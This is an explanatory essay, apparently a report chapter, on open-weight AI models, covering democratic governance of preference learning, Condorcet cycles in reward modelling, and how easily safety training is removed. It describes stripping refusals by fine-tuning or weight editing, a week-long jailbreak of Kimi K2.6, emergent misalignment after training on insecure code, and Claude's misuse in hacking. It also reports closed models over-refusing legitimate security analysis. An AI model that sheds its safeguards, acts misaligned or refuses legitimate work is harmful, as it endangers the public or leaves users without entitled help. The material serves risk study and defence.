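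Such knowledge helps whoever has the most capable models, including the closed developers, so it can make AI better behaved without making anyone less dependent on those developers. This is a success for open infrastructure if the main concern is safety, but much less of one if the main concern is the distribution of power.

Outsiders are most likely to fill gaps in the range of aligned models where large companies have little reason to do so. A group that wants an assistant for a language with few speakers, or one that follows a public institution's rules rather than a company's, can't count on Anthropic or OpenAI to offer it. For such groups, a good open base model, even a year-old one, may be more useful than access to the latest closed model.

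## Whose preferences a model is trained to follow

Some supporters of open models claim that alignment becomes more legitimate when more people can do it. A few companies decide how the most popular assistants answer questions about religion, politics and family life, and the public never voted to give them that role. If any competent group can train a model on its own preferences, those companies no longer decide for everyone. This argument is partly about democracy, and the word "democratic" has several meanings.

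### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four goals. Democratizing use means making AI easy for many people to use. Democratizing development means letting more people help design and build it. Democratizing profits means spreading the wealth it creates. Democratizing governance means giving people affected by AI more influence over decisions about the other three.

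Open preference learning mainly helps more people take part in developing AI. Seger and colleagues list shared models, free tools and coordinated volunteer projects as ways to do this, and OpenAssistant and TRL fit that description well. Open preference learning also helps somewhat to widen the use of AI, for example when someone tunes an assistant for a language that the large companies neglect. But ChatGPT reached a huge public without open weights.

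Releasing a model's weights does little to spread the profits from AI. Someone who fine-tunes a free model can sell the result, but the people who supply the preferences usually get a wage or nothing. Seger and colleagues discuss proposals for sharing profits that include taxes, philanthropy and a pledge by AI companies to donate part of any extraordinary profits, none of which requires open weights.

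Governance is the difficult case because releasing a model affects everyone, but usually one company decides whether to do it. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, defended his company's open releases by objecting to control by "a centralised, unelected entity". But Stability AI was also unelected when it made that decision. If the public would have preferred restricted access, an open release lets more people develop AI but makes its governance less democratic. Seger and colleagues put governance first for this reason. They think wider access is desirable only if the people it affects want it, and suggest calling the rest "broad accessibility".

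On one definition, a decision is legitimate when people accept that the process behind it was fair and well considered, even if they dislike the outcome. By that standard, the number of groups able to train a model is weak evidence that decisions about a model's behaviour are legitimate. A group that dislikes how Claude discusses abortion can leave and train its own assistant, but it gains no say over Claude, which its members' neighbours and employers may continue to use. The ability to leave still has some value, since a company that can lose users has a reason to listen to them.

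Researchers rarely make these distinctions. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that papers using the word "democratization" mostly aim at wider access and use, and that 75% state no goal for it. OpenAssistant's subtitle is "Democratizing Large Language Model Alignment", by which its organisers mainly meant giving more researchers data to work with.

### When majority preference runs in a circle

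A more technical argument for letting many groups train models is that one model sometimes can't represent them all. Suppose a hundred people from three districts judge three answers to a user whose mother has just died. One offers religious comfort, one offers secular comfort, and one is a practical checklist.

| District | People | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
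| North | 40 | Religious | Secular | Practical |
| East | 35 | Secular | Practical | Religious |
| South | 25 | Practical | Religious | Secular |

North and South prefer the religious answer to the secular one, a majority of 65. North and East prefer the secular answer to the practical one, a majority of 75. But East and South prefer the practical answer to the religious one, a majority of 60. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet the majority preferences form a loop, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

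A reward model gives each answer one score. If most people in a group prefer a religious answer to a secular one, most prefer the secular answer to a practical one, and most prefer the practical answer to the religious one, no set of scores can match all three preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no such cycle.

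Training still gives each answer a score. If the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the answers by the sum of their win rates. The secular answer wins 35% of its comparisons with the religious one and 75% of those with the practical one, for a total of 1.10. The religious answer totals 1.05 and the practical answer 0.85. The secular answer's best-fitting score is about 0.07 higher than the religious answer's, so the reward model predicts that 52% of people prefer the secular answer to the religious one, when only 35% do.

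A language model that only maximised this reward would always give the secular answer, although 65 of the hundred people prefer the religious one. The penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces this effect. With β at 0.1, training would about double the ratio of the secular answer's probability to the religious one's. DPO has the same limitation, because its formula also gives each answer a single implied score.

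The answer that the same hundred people are said to prefer also depends on the counting rule, a choice most of them would never hear about. OpenAssistant's version of Tideman's method skips any majority preference that would form a cycle with larger ones. Here it would accept secular over practical (75 people) and religious over secular (65), then skip practical over religious (60), so the religious answer would win.

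Another approach drops the single score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer, which can represent preferences that run in a circle. Developers then train the language model as if it were playing a game against a rival, with each rewarded for giving the answer that people are predicted to prefer. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best strategy in the example is to give the religious answer 50% of the time, the practical one 30% and the secular one 20%. Every district would sometimes get its favourite answer, but the model has no information about who is asking, so only about 35% of users would get theirs, the same share as if it always gave the secular answer.

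Training a separate model for each district avoids the problem, because no district's own ranking is circular. A reward model for North, for example, can score the three answers 2, 1 and 0, and all hundred people can get their favourite. This requires three sets of preference data and three rounds of testing. A closed developer could also offer three versions, or one model that adapts to the user, but it would decide which versions existed. With open weights, South could train its own model even if no company thought 25 customers were worth serving.

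How often such circles matter in practice is uncertain. Liu and colleagues show that circles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows, but their proof assumes that people's rankings vary at random and that every ranking is possible. Real preferences are more orderly. Separate models help even when there is no circle, because a permanent minority loses every vote in a pooled dataset.

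A model can learn a group's values from preference data only if the data include answers on which groups differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that such answers are often missing. When they sampled four answers from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged over 21 models, included an answer that reflected traditional or religious values. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Models trained on the usual samples barely moved towards the values they were supposed to learn, while those trained on the varied samples beat the original model in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the training worked but not that people liked the new models better.

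Two groups with very different values could therefore end up with nearly identical assistants if each ran DPO on ordinary model-written answers.

### Who supplies the preferences

The panels behind early assistants were small. OpenAI used 40 contractors, and Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators behind Anthropic's public comparison data. Several projects have since tried to include more people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited participants from around the world. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked the American public to write rules for a model. Zhang and colleagues at Meta ran a large survey and then collected a separate dataset called Community Alignment.

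| Project | People | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers, of whom 270 answered a survey | Volunteers wrote and ranked conversations | Respondents were 89.1% male with a median age of 26 |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid English speakers, born in 75 countries | They rated answers from 21 models in 8,011 live conversations | The ranking of models changes with who is asked |
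| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | They proposed rules and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the winners | The model showed less social bias and was equally capable |
| Meta's survey | 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | They chose among four answers to everyday prompts | The English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences |
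| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries | They made 233,319 comparisons between deliberately varied answers | Varied answers let the data record a wider range of preferences, and 66% of comparisons are not in English |

OpenAssistant had by far the most contributors of the projects that produced training data, but an open invitation doesn't attract a cross-section of the public. Kilcher and colleagues advertised their survey on the project's Discord channel and heard from about 2% of the volunteers, probably the more active ones. That bias is less of a problem because a small number of very active people wrote much of the data. The organisers also told volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first when ranking replies, and not to rank them by personal beliefs. So the rankings reflect the organisers' standards at least as much as the volunteers'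 values.

PRISM asked participants for personal judgements and encouraged them to raise controversial subjects. Model rankings varied considerably with where participants came from. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, while Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four models.

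Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of ten people were more likely than panels of a hundred to pick a model that suited the population badly. Panels of a hundred white Americans chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but suited non-white Americans worse. A good average can therefore hide a loss for a minority, which is a reason to publish who gave each rating. PRISM and Community Alignment include this information, but Anthropic's 2022 data do not.

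Collective Constitutional AI came closest to making governance democratic. It built on Anthropic's method of training a model with a "constitution", a written list of principles for choosing between answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than thousands of crowdworkers' choices. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online deliberation platform. Software sorted voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 50% in the other scored 0.45, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement with 86% and 85% agreement scored 0.73 and passed.

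*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens this by letting a smaller group block a rule it dislikes, but the group can't add a rule that only its members want. The organisers also had a lot of influence. They wrote 21 opening statements, removed many submissions as duplicate, irrelevant or offensive, and kept the final list about as long as Anthropic's own. The two lists shared roughly half their ideas, and the public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

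The resulting model scored lower than its counterpart on all nine measures of social bias. But it reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well across the whole spectrum, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. Many people evidently want an impartial assistant more than one that shares their views. In PRISM's opening survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Alignment with their own values averaged 54, and the scores varied widely.

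This experiment in governance took place inside a closed developer. Huang and colleagues published the votes and the code, so others can repeat the process, but the participants shaped an experimental model while Claude used Anthropic's own list. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) call the experiment and Meta's public consultations, the Community Forums, initial steps. With open weights, a city or a trade union could run such a process and be sure that it could use the result. But open weights don't require anyone to consult the public, and the open projects that trained assistants on GPT-4's judgements didn't do so.

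### Values that others reject

People who are free to align a model with their own values can choose values that others find repugnant. A ministry could collect preference pairs in which the preferred answer always denies that the police shot protesters. An extremist movement could train an assistant to recruit teenagers. Both models would be aligned in the sense that they follow their preference data.

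Pluralists argue that no outsider is entitled to choose for everyone. Seger and colleagues cite Mostaque's remark that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Meta's survey supports part of this view, since it shows that today's models lean towards secular and self-expression values that many people don't share. If a few companies imposed one list of acceptable values, they would probably get much of it wrong.

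But the same survey found wide disagreement within all five countries, and "the Vietnamese" are presumably no more united. In practice, a decision left to a nation may be made by whoever governs it. Pluralism is most convincing when the people who choose a model's values also live with the results. Neither the citizens who use the ministry's assistant nor the people whom the extremists hate chose the values of the model that affects them. Kirk and colleagues make a related distinction between preferences that harm the person who holds them and preferences that conflict with other people's interests.

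Pluralists have a good reply on censorship. Exiles can download the same base model and train an honest assistant, whereas a government can censor a few closed services by pressuring the companies that run them. How much this helps depends on whether people inside the country can get the exiles' version. A government that blocks foreign websites may be able to block that too, although a file that runs on a laptop is harder to block than a website. Pluralists have no similar reply on extremism, because training a peaceful assistant does not help the victims of an extremist one.

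The opposing answer is that some limits should bind every model, whatever its owners prefer. Societies already accept such limits elsewhere, and Seger and colleagues give restricted medicines and nuclear treaties as examples. Most people probably agree on a short list of limits, such as refusing to help plan a massacre. In Collective Constitutional AI, opinion on most statements was not very polarised. However, the participants were all American, and it is easier to agree that an assistant should be respectful than on what it should say about a particular religion. The process also left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles.

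If companies write the list of limits, power is again in unelected hands, which was the original complaint. If governments write it, the ministry responsible for censorship can help decide what goes on it and present its own rules as limits. A ban on "content that endangers public order" might cover both bomb recipes and calls for a strike. Seger and colleagues suggest giving such questions to a random sample of the affected population, which could be the whole world's, with experts to advise it. This would be fairer than either alternative, but governments and developers would still have to accept the decision, including those whose conduct it condemned.

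A short list of limits based on serious harm to others is the most defensible, since it is hard to expand to cover other things and most groups could accept it. It works much better against the extremist's assistant than against the censor's, because a model that stays silent about a shooting doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Even a list that everyone agreed on would need enforcement, and someone who has the weights can try to remove the limits with further training.

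## How well safety training survives once weights are public

Anyone with a model's weights can usually remove its refusals at little cost, by training it further or editing the weights directly, while keeping most of its ability. The Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. People alter Google's Gemma models in the same way, and Google calls this "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

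Safety training is easy to remove because it changes a model's answers much more than its knowledge, most of which comes from the base model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that post-training rarely alters that knowledge deeply enough to stop further training from bringing it back.

### How many altered models exist

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that had been edited to remove their refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* on WXXI News. By October the number had passed 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

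These counts are rough. CBS counted the results for one search phrase and NPR doesn't explain its method, so the rise since May may partly reflect different counting methods. Neither count includes models that people altered by other means, shared elsewhere or kept to themselves. But one popular model can appear many times in different sizes and file formats, and a listing doesn't prove that the removal worked or that the model is any good. The 8,000 make up about 0.3% of the more than 3 million models on the site.

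The counts also don't show who uses the models or for what. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. But one person or an automated system can download the same file repeatedly, and he has some interest in his tool looking popular. Because the models run on people's own machines, WXXI News found only anecdotes about how they are used, some involving criminals and extremists. Experts it spoke to also described legitimate uses in security research and police work.

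Refusals can hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' code after the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News.

### Losing refusals by accident

Developers can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Qi and others reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could undo a model's safeguards, and later studies have found the same. In one experiment from *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, then tested it with harmful requests from three public collections. The requests succeeded 33 to 38% of the time. The model may have failed on some of them before the medical training, but the paper describes the loss of refusals as substantial.

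The same model answered 79% of the medical questions correctly. A developer who tested only its medical knowledge would have seen nothing wrong. Training on a general collection of instructions produced a similar pattern, so the problem isn't limited to medicine.

Refusals depend on patterns of activity inside the model, which training for another purpose can disturb. The method in *RefusalGuard* protects these patterns during fine-tuning, but the model performs slightly worse on the new task. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing the model afterwards by copying the pattern behind refusals from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Either method could help a developer who wants to keep the refusals, but someone who wants to remove them can skip the protection or reverse the repair.

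Fine-tuning can also damage the safety training of closed models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the studies showing this damage used closed developers' fine-tuning services. But those developers can test and filter a customer's version, whereas someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights has to arrange any testing and filtering themselves.

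A model trained in one narrow bad habit, such as writing code with security holes, may start to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "broad (yet uneven)", since the model behaves much worse on some questions than on others.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) looked for the effect in twelve open-weight models. The researchers trained one copy of each model on insecure material and another on secure material, then compared the copies' alignment scores. They repeated the comparison with a second random seed for all but one model. The table gives some of the results. A positive number means the insecure copy behaved worse.

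| Model | First run | Second run | Reliable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | +3.06 | +4.42 | In both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 | +1.21 | In both runs |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06 | In the second run only |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 | +0.35 | In neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.18 | In neither |

Of the 12 models tested, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed emergent misalignment in both runs. Three showed it in one of the two runs, and seven didn't show it at all. The effect is therefore real, but developers can often fine-tune an open model on slightly flawed data without causing it.

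Two details in these results should still worry honest developers. Both of the consistently affected models are very large, and none of the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer showed the effect. A small group might reasonably test its data on a small model first to save money, see no problem, and then train a large model that misbehaves. The results also changed between runs that differed only in random seed, so testing one trained copy reveals little about how another will behave.

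Adjusting the training schedule may not help much. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several schedules on one narrow task and found none that taught the task as well while keeping the model better behaved overall. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the narrow training from its internal activity beforehand, which might eventually help developers look for such failures.

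For now, a group that fine-tunes a well-behaved model can't rely on the original developer's safety tests. A clinic that teaches an open model to summarise patient notes needs to check, after each round of training, whether the model still refuses dangerous requests and behaves sensibly on subjects unrelated to medicine.

### What counts as tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how much further training or editing a safeguard withstands before it fails. Researchers often measure it in training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. That number means little by itself, because a thousand steps may cost someone almost nothing. A more useful measure compares two costs:

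relative tamper resistance = U / A

U is the cost of undoing the safeguard, and A is the cost of getting the same ability another way, such as by hiring an expert.

Suppose A, the cost of getting some harmful skill by another route, is $50,000, and removing a model's refusals costs $50. The ratio of the second cost to the first is 0.001, so the refusals hardly matter to anyone prepared to spend a lot. Now suppose the model never learned the relevant facts, and teaching it takes $30,000 of specialist text and $100 of computing. The ratio rises to about 0.6. Teaching the model is still the cheaper route, so a person who wants the skill will choose it, but leaving the facts out has raised the price from $50 to $30,100.

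Strengthening a safeguard stops helping once removing it costs more than getting the same capability another way. If removal cost $200,000, someone who could hire an expert for $50,000 would do that instead. If another developer releases an equally capable model without the safeguard, the alternative costs only as much as a download, and the first model's safeguard no longer protects anyone, even though it is as hard to remove as before.

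U can also fall sharply, because only the first person has to pay the $30,100. If that person publishes the specialist text or the altered model, everyone else gets the ability for free, and the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that people do share such work. Price also isn't the only difference between hiring an expert and using a model, since an expert might report a suspicious client to the police and a model running on a laptop won't.

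The invented figures are fairly close to published ones. The heaviest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. They used text from a collection of about 24,000 documents on sensitive but fairly harmless biology. The collection and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that good data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and so could be a bigger obstacle than computing. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort it takes to prepare truly dangerous data or how well training on it would work.

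### Training a model to resist

One kind of defence trains a finished base model to resist tampering. During this further training, the developer repeatedly tampers with the model and adjusts it so that the safeguard survives. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied this method to restricting dangerous knowledge and to refusing harmful requests, and reported that it was the first to withstand the demanding tests it used.

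Qi and others in 2024 and Che and others in 2025 soon questioned this after testing how durable such safeguards were. O'Brien and colleagues summarise the two studies as finding that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing noticeably less fluent and damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone. They left it out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate to run.

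Casper and colleagues describe a gap between what inventors of safeguards claim and what outside testers find. Inventors often report that a safeguard withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In outside tests, the best result is several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so these numbers are closer than they look. But several hundred steps is still very little, since anyone with the hardware and skill to run a hundred can easily run a few thousand.

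A likely reason for the gap is that each method trains the model against a narrow set of attacks, so the model may resist other attacks much less. *TamperBench* (2026) therefore tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences of this type were "largely unsuccessful". It also found no general rule about which models resist best. Post-training had opposite effects on tamper resistance in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, so a developer can't assume that a result for one family holds for another.

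Such defences could still be worthwhile if they prevented accidental losses, but the evidence for that isn't encouraging either. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and found that harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering removes text about a dangerous subject before the base model trains on it, which leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this approach.

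O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text but with different filters. The filters first searched every document for suspicious terms. A simple version removed any document containing at least two. A more careful version passed those documents to a small language model, which judged whether they were really a problem. The strictest filter removed about one document in twelve. Filtering took about 2,900 chip-hours, less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

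The researchers used multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also added a version in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities.

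The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the subject that the filters had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either. This is the strongest published result for any safeguard on an open-weight model, although the failed attack would have cost only about $100 in computing.

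Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions from biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Combining the filter with circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers argue that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about simple facts, but it is less convincing if a model can explain ten difficult papers to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand them. Nobody has measured how well a large model does that in a field it knows nothing about.

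Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It seems to remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. In some experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to provoke into producing it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that such models could be too "naive" to recognise malicious requests. A filtered model might therefore try to help someone make a weapon, but give them incorrect scientific information.

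Evidence from a larger model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, is less favourable. OpenAI filtered its training data, but Casper and colleagues, citing a study by Wallace and others, report in their survey that this was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. Casper and O'Brien led both the survey and *Deep Ignorance*, so the survey's generally favourable view of filtering isn't independent confirmation.

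Hacking is a harder case than biology, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to program or defend one. A filter that removed all of this knowledge would ruin the model for many honest users. Whether a more selective filter could work is an open question.

Filtering also has to happen before the base model is trained, so a group that starts from somebody else's weights, as most outsiders do, can't apply it.

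### Knowledge in removable parts

A filtered model is also less useful to a virologist with legitimate questions about viruses. A developer could train one version for the public and another for vetted scientists, but each would need its own enormous training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to produce several versions from one run. Most of the researchers work at the consultancy AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

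One method adds small modules to the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general part and its virology module. This training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general part. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, and deleting it removes much of that knowledge.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio:

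compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needs to predict a kind of text equally well / all of the ordinary model's training steps

A ratio of 1 means the modular model predicts this text as well as an ordinary model does at the end of training. A ratio of 0.5 means it predicts the text only as well as the ordinary model does halfway through training.

The first experiment used a model of 26 million parameters and two million children's stories sorted by topic. The ratio was 0.99 for stories about alien encounters, whose module was left in place, and 0.61 for stories about deadlines, whose module was switched off. A model trained without the deadline stories scored 0.65 on them, so deleting the module worked about as well as filtering those stories out of the training data. Neither 0.61 nor 0.65 is close to zero because any model trained on other stories can predict much of a new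 one.

The next experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting modules again came close to filtering, and one training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. Modules did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject label. The average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering lets unlabelled virology text train the whole model, whereas a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of it.

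The researchers also tried to teach the removed subjects back to the model. The modular version resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model and much better than one whose knowledge they had tried to erase after training. But they used only about half a million tokens, hundreds of times fewer than *Deep Ignorance* did, and they describe the attacker they had in mind as limited. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the ability.

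Removal appeared to improve as the models grew to 5 billion parameters, as measured by the compute ratio, which compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. But the larger models were still better than the small ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone worried about misuse. Amazon's Ergo is also about 220 times as large as the biggest model in these experiments. Nobody has checked whether the separation survives instruction tuning and preference learning, so the method has not yet produced a working assistant.

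A developer of an open-weight model would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, because anyone could switch disabled modules back on. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users, while the public would get most of the benefits of open weights without the most sensitive parts.

In his July position on open weights, Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentioned this research among the possibly promising ways to make such models safer. But Anthropic has not used it in any of its own products and isn't sure it ever will. Like filtering, the method works less well when harmful and useful abilities overlap, as they do in hacking.

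### What nobody can measure yet

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The problems cover every stage from collecting data to tracing models after release, and many involve measurement.

| Stage | Problems | Examples of what remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Which harms filtering prevents, and whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless text |
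| Training methods | 3 | How well a model can use supplied material on a subject it never learned |
| Tampering tests | 4 | The worst that a determined person could do to a model, and how to compare results between tests |
| Staged release | 3 | How easily outsiders could reconstruct a part of the model that the developer keeps back |
| Tracing models | 3 | Which original an altered model came from, when thousands of new models may appear in a day |

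Problems with tampering tests make every result on defences hard to interpret. Researchers report resistance in steps, tokens, computing power or human effort, with no agreed way to convert one into another. A test can prove only that a safeguard fails, because someone may later find a better attack on one that passes. Most studies also test only fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in several other ways. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to tampering to create a meaningful barrier.

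If researchers could trace each altered model on Hugging Face to its original, they could tell whether 8,000 listings represent thousands of different systems or many copies of a few popular ones. Current methods compare models in pairs, which requires too many comparisons on a site that size. Even perfect tracing wouldn't show what people do with a model on their own computers.

Developers could fill some of these gaps by publishing their own tests, but few do. Casper and colleagues read the documents for ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety, often in a sentence or two. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how tampering affected the model. The other nine may have run such tests without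 reporting them, but a group choosing a model to build on can't learn from their documents how long the safeguards are likely to last.

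## The argument from misuse and unmonitored fine-tuning

Critics of open weights argue that a capable model helps people who want to do harm, and that the developer can do little about it once the weights are public. They worry especially about unmonitored fine-tuning, the further training of downloaded weights that the original developer can't see or stop. The argument has five premises:

1. People can remove the model's safeguards.
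2. Nobody sees what they then do with it.
3. The developer can't recall the release.
4. The model adds to what dangerous people could already do.
5. Defenders don't gain as much from it as attackers do.

If all five are true, the release makes misuse worse, although its benefits could still outweigh that harm. The points about safeguards, secrecy and recall would apply equally to a model with no dangerous abilities. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much dangerous ability a model adds and who benefits from it.

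### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Removing a model's refusals usually costs little, and some people get past them without any retraining. According to CBS News, Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, needed a week of conversation with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to get past its restrictions. The model then produced dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard told Moonshot but received no reply. After such a warning, a closed developer can change the model for every user at once, whereas Moonshot could fix only its own service and later versions.

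People misuse closed models too. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* relays an Anthropic report that a state-sponsored group had built Claude into an automated hacking operation against 30 targets around the world. In 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

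Safeguards on closed models also fail, but the public knows about these failures because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had nothing to report. A count of known cases therefore can't show which kind of model people misuse more.

Investigators can sometimes discover misuse of open models from the victim's side. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An agent is software that lets a model carry out tasks. Because an open-source agent can run on a closed model, the finding doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

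Developers could monitor some use of downloaded models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three places where people run them: their own machines, rented general-purpose computers, and services that specialise in hosting AI models. The specialised services know which models they run, so developers could arrange some monitoring with them. The best models are so large that they need expensive hardware, which pushes users towards these services. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters fill the memory of four H100 chips, which together cost about $100,000 at the early 2025 price.

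A hobbyist will usually pay a hosting service instead of buying chips. But a government or a successful criminal group can afford the chips, or can rent general-purpose computers from a company that doesn't look at what runs on them. Monitoring by hosts would therefore mostly catch people who have little money or aren't careful. Hosts would also have trouble recognizing bad intent, as closed developers already do. Security staff search for software flaws as part of their job, so a request to find one is weak evidence that the user means harm.

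The claim that released weights can't be recalled is harder to dispute, since people can keep sharing copies after the developer and the hosting sites remove the file. If somebody later discovers a training method that makes an old open model more dangerous, anyone with a copy can apply that method.

Z.ai seems to have taken this into account. It released GLM-5.3's weights only after vetted security partners had tested the model for two weeks. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, as saying he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. Z.ai said that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who downloads the weights gets a model with that training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

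### Marginal risk

A model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus that is also in any good library. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Their framework has six steps. They applied it in 2024 to the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break into computers:

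1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to search software for flaws automatically.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had free tools for this, including programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe existing defences.** Companies layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, run the same tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
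4. **Look for evidence that open models add risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used an open model in this way.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models don't dramatically favour attackers.

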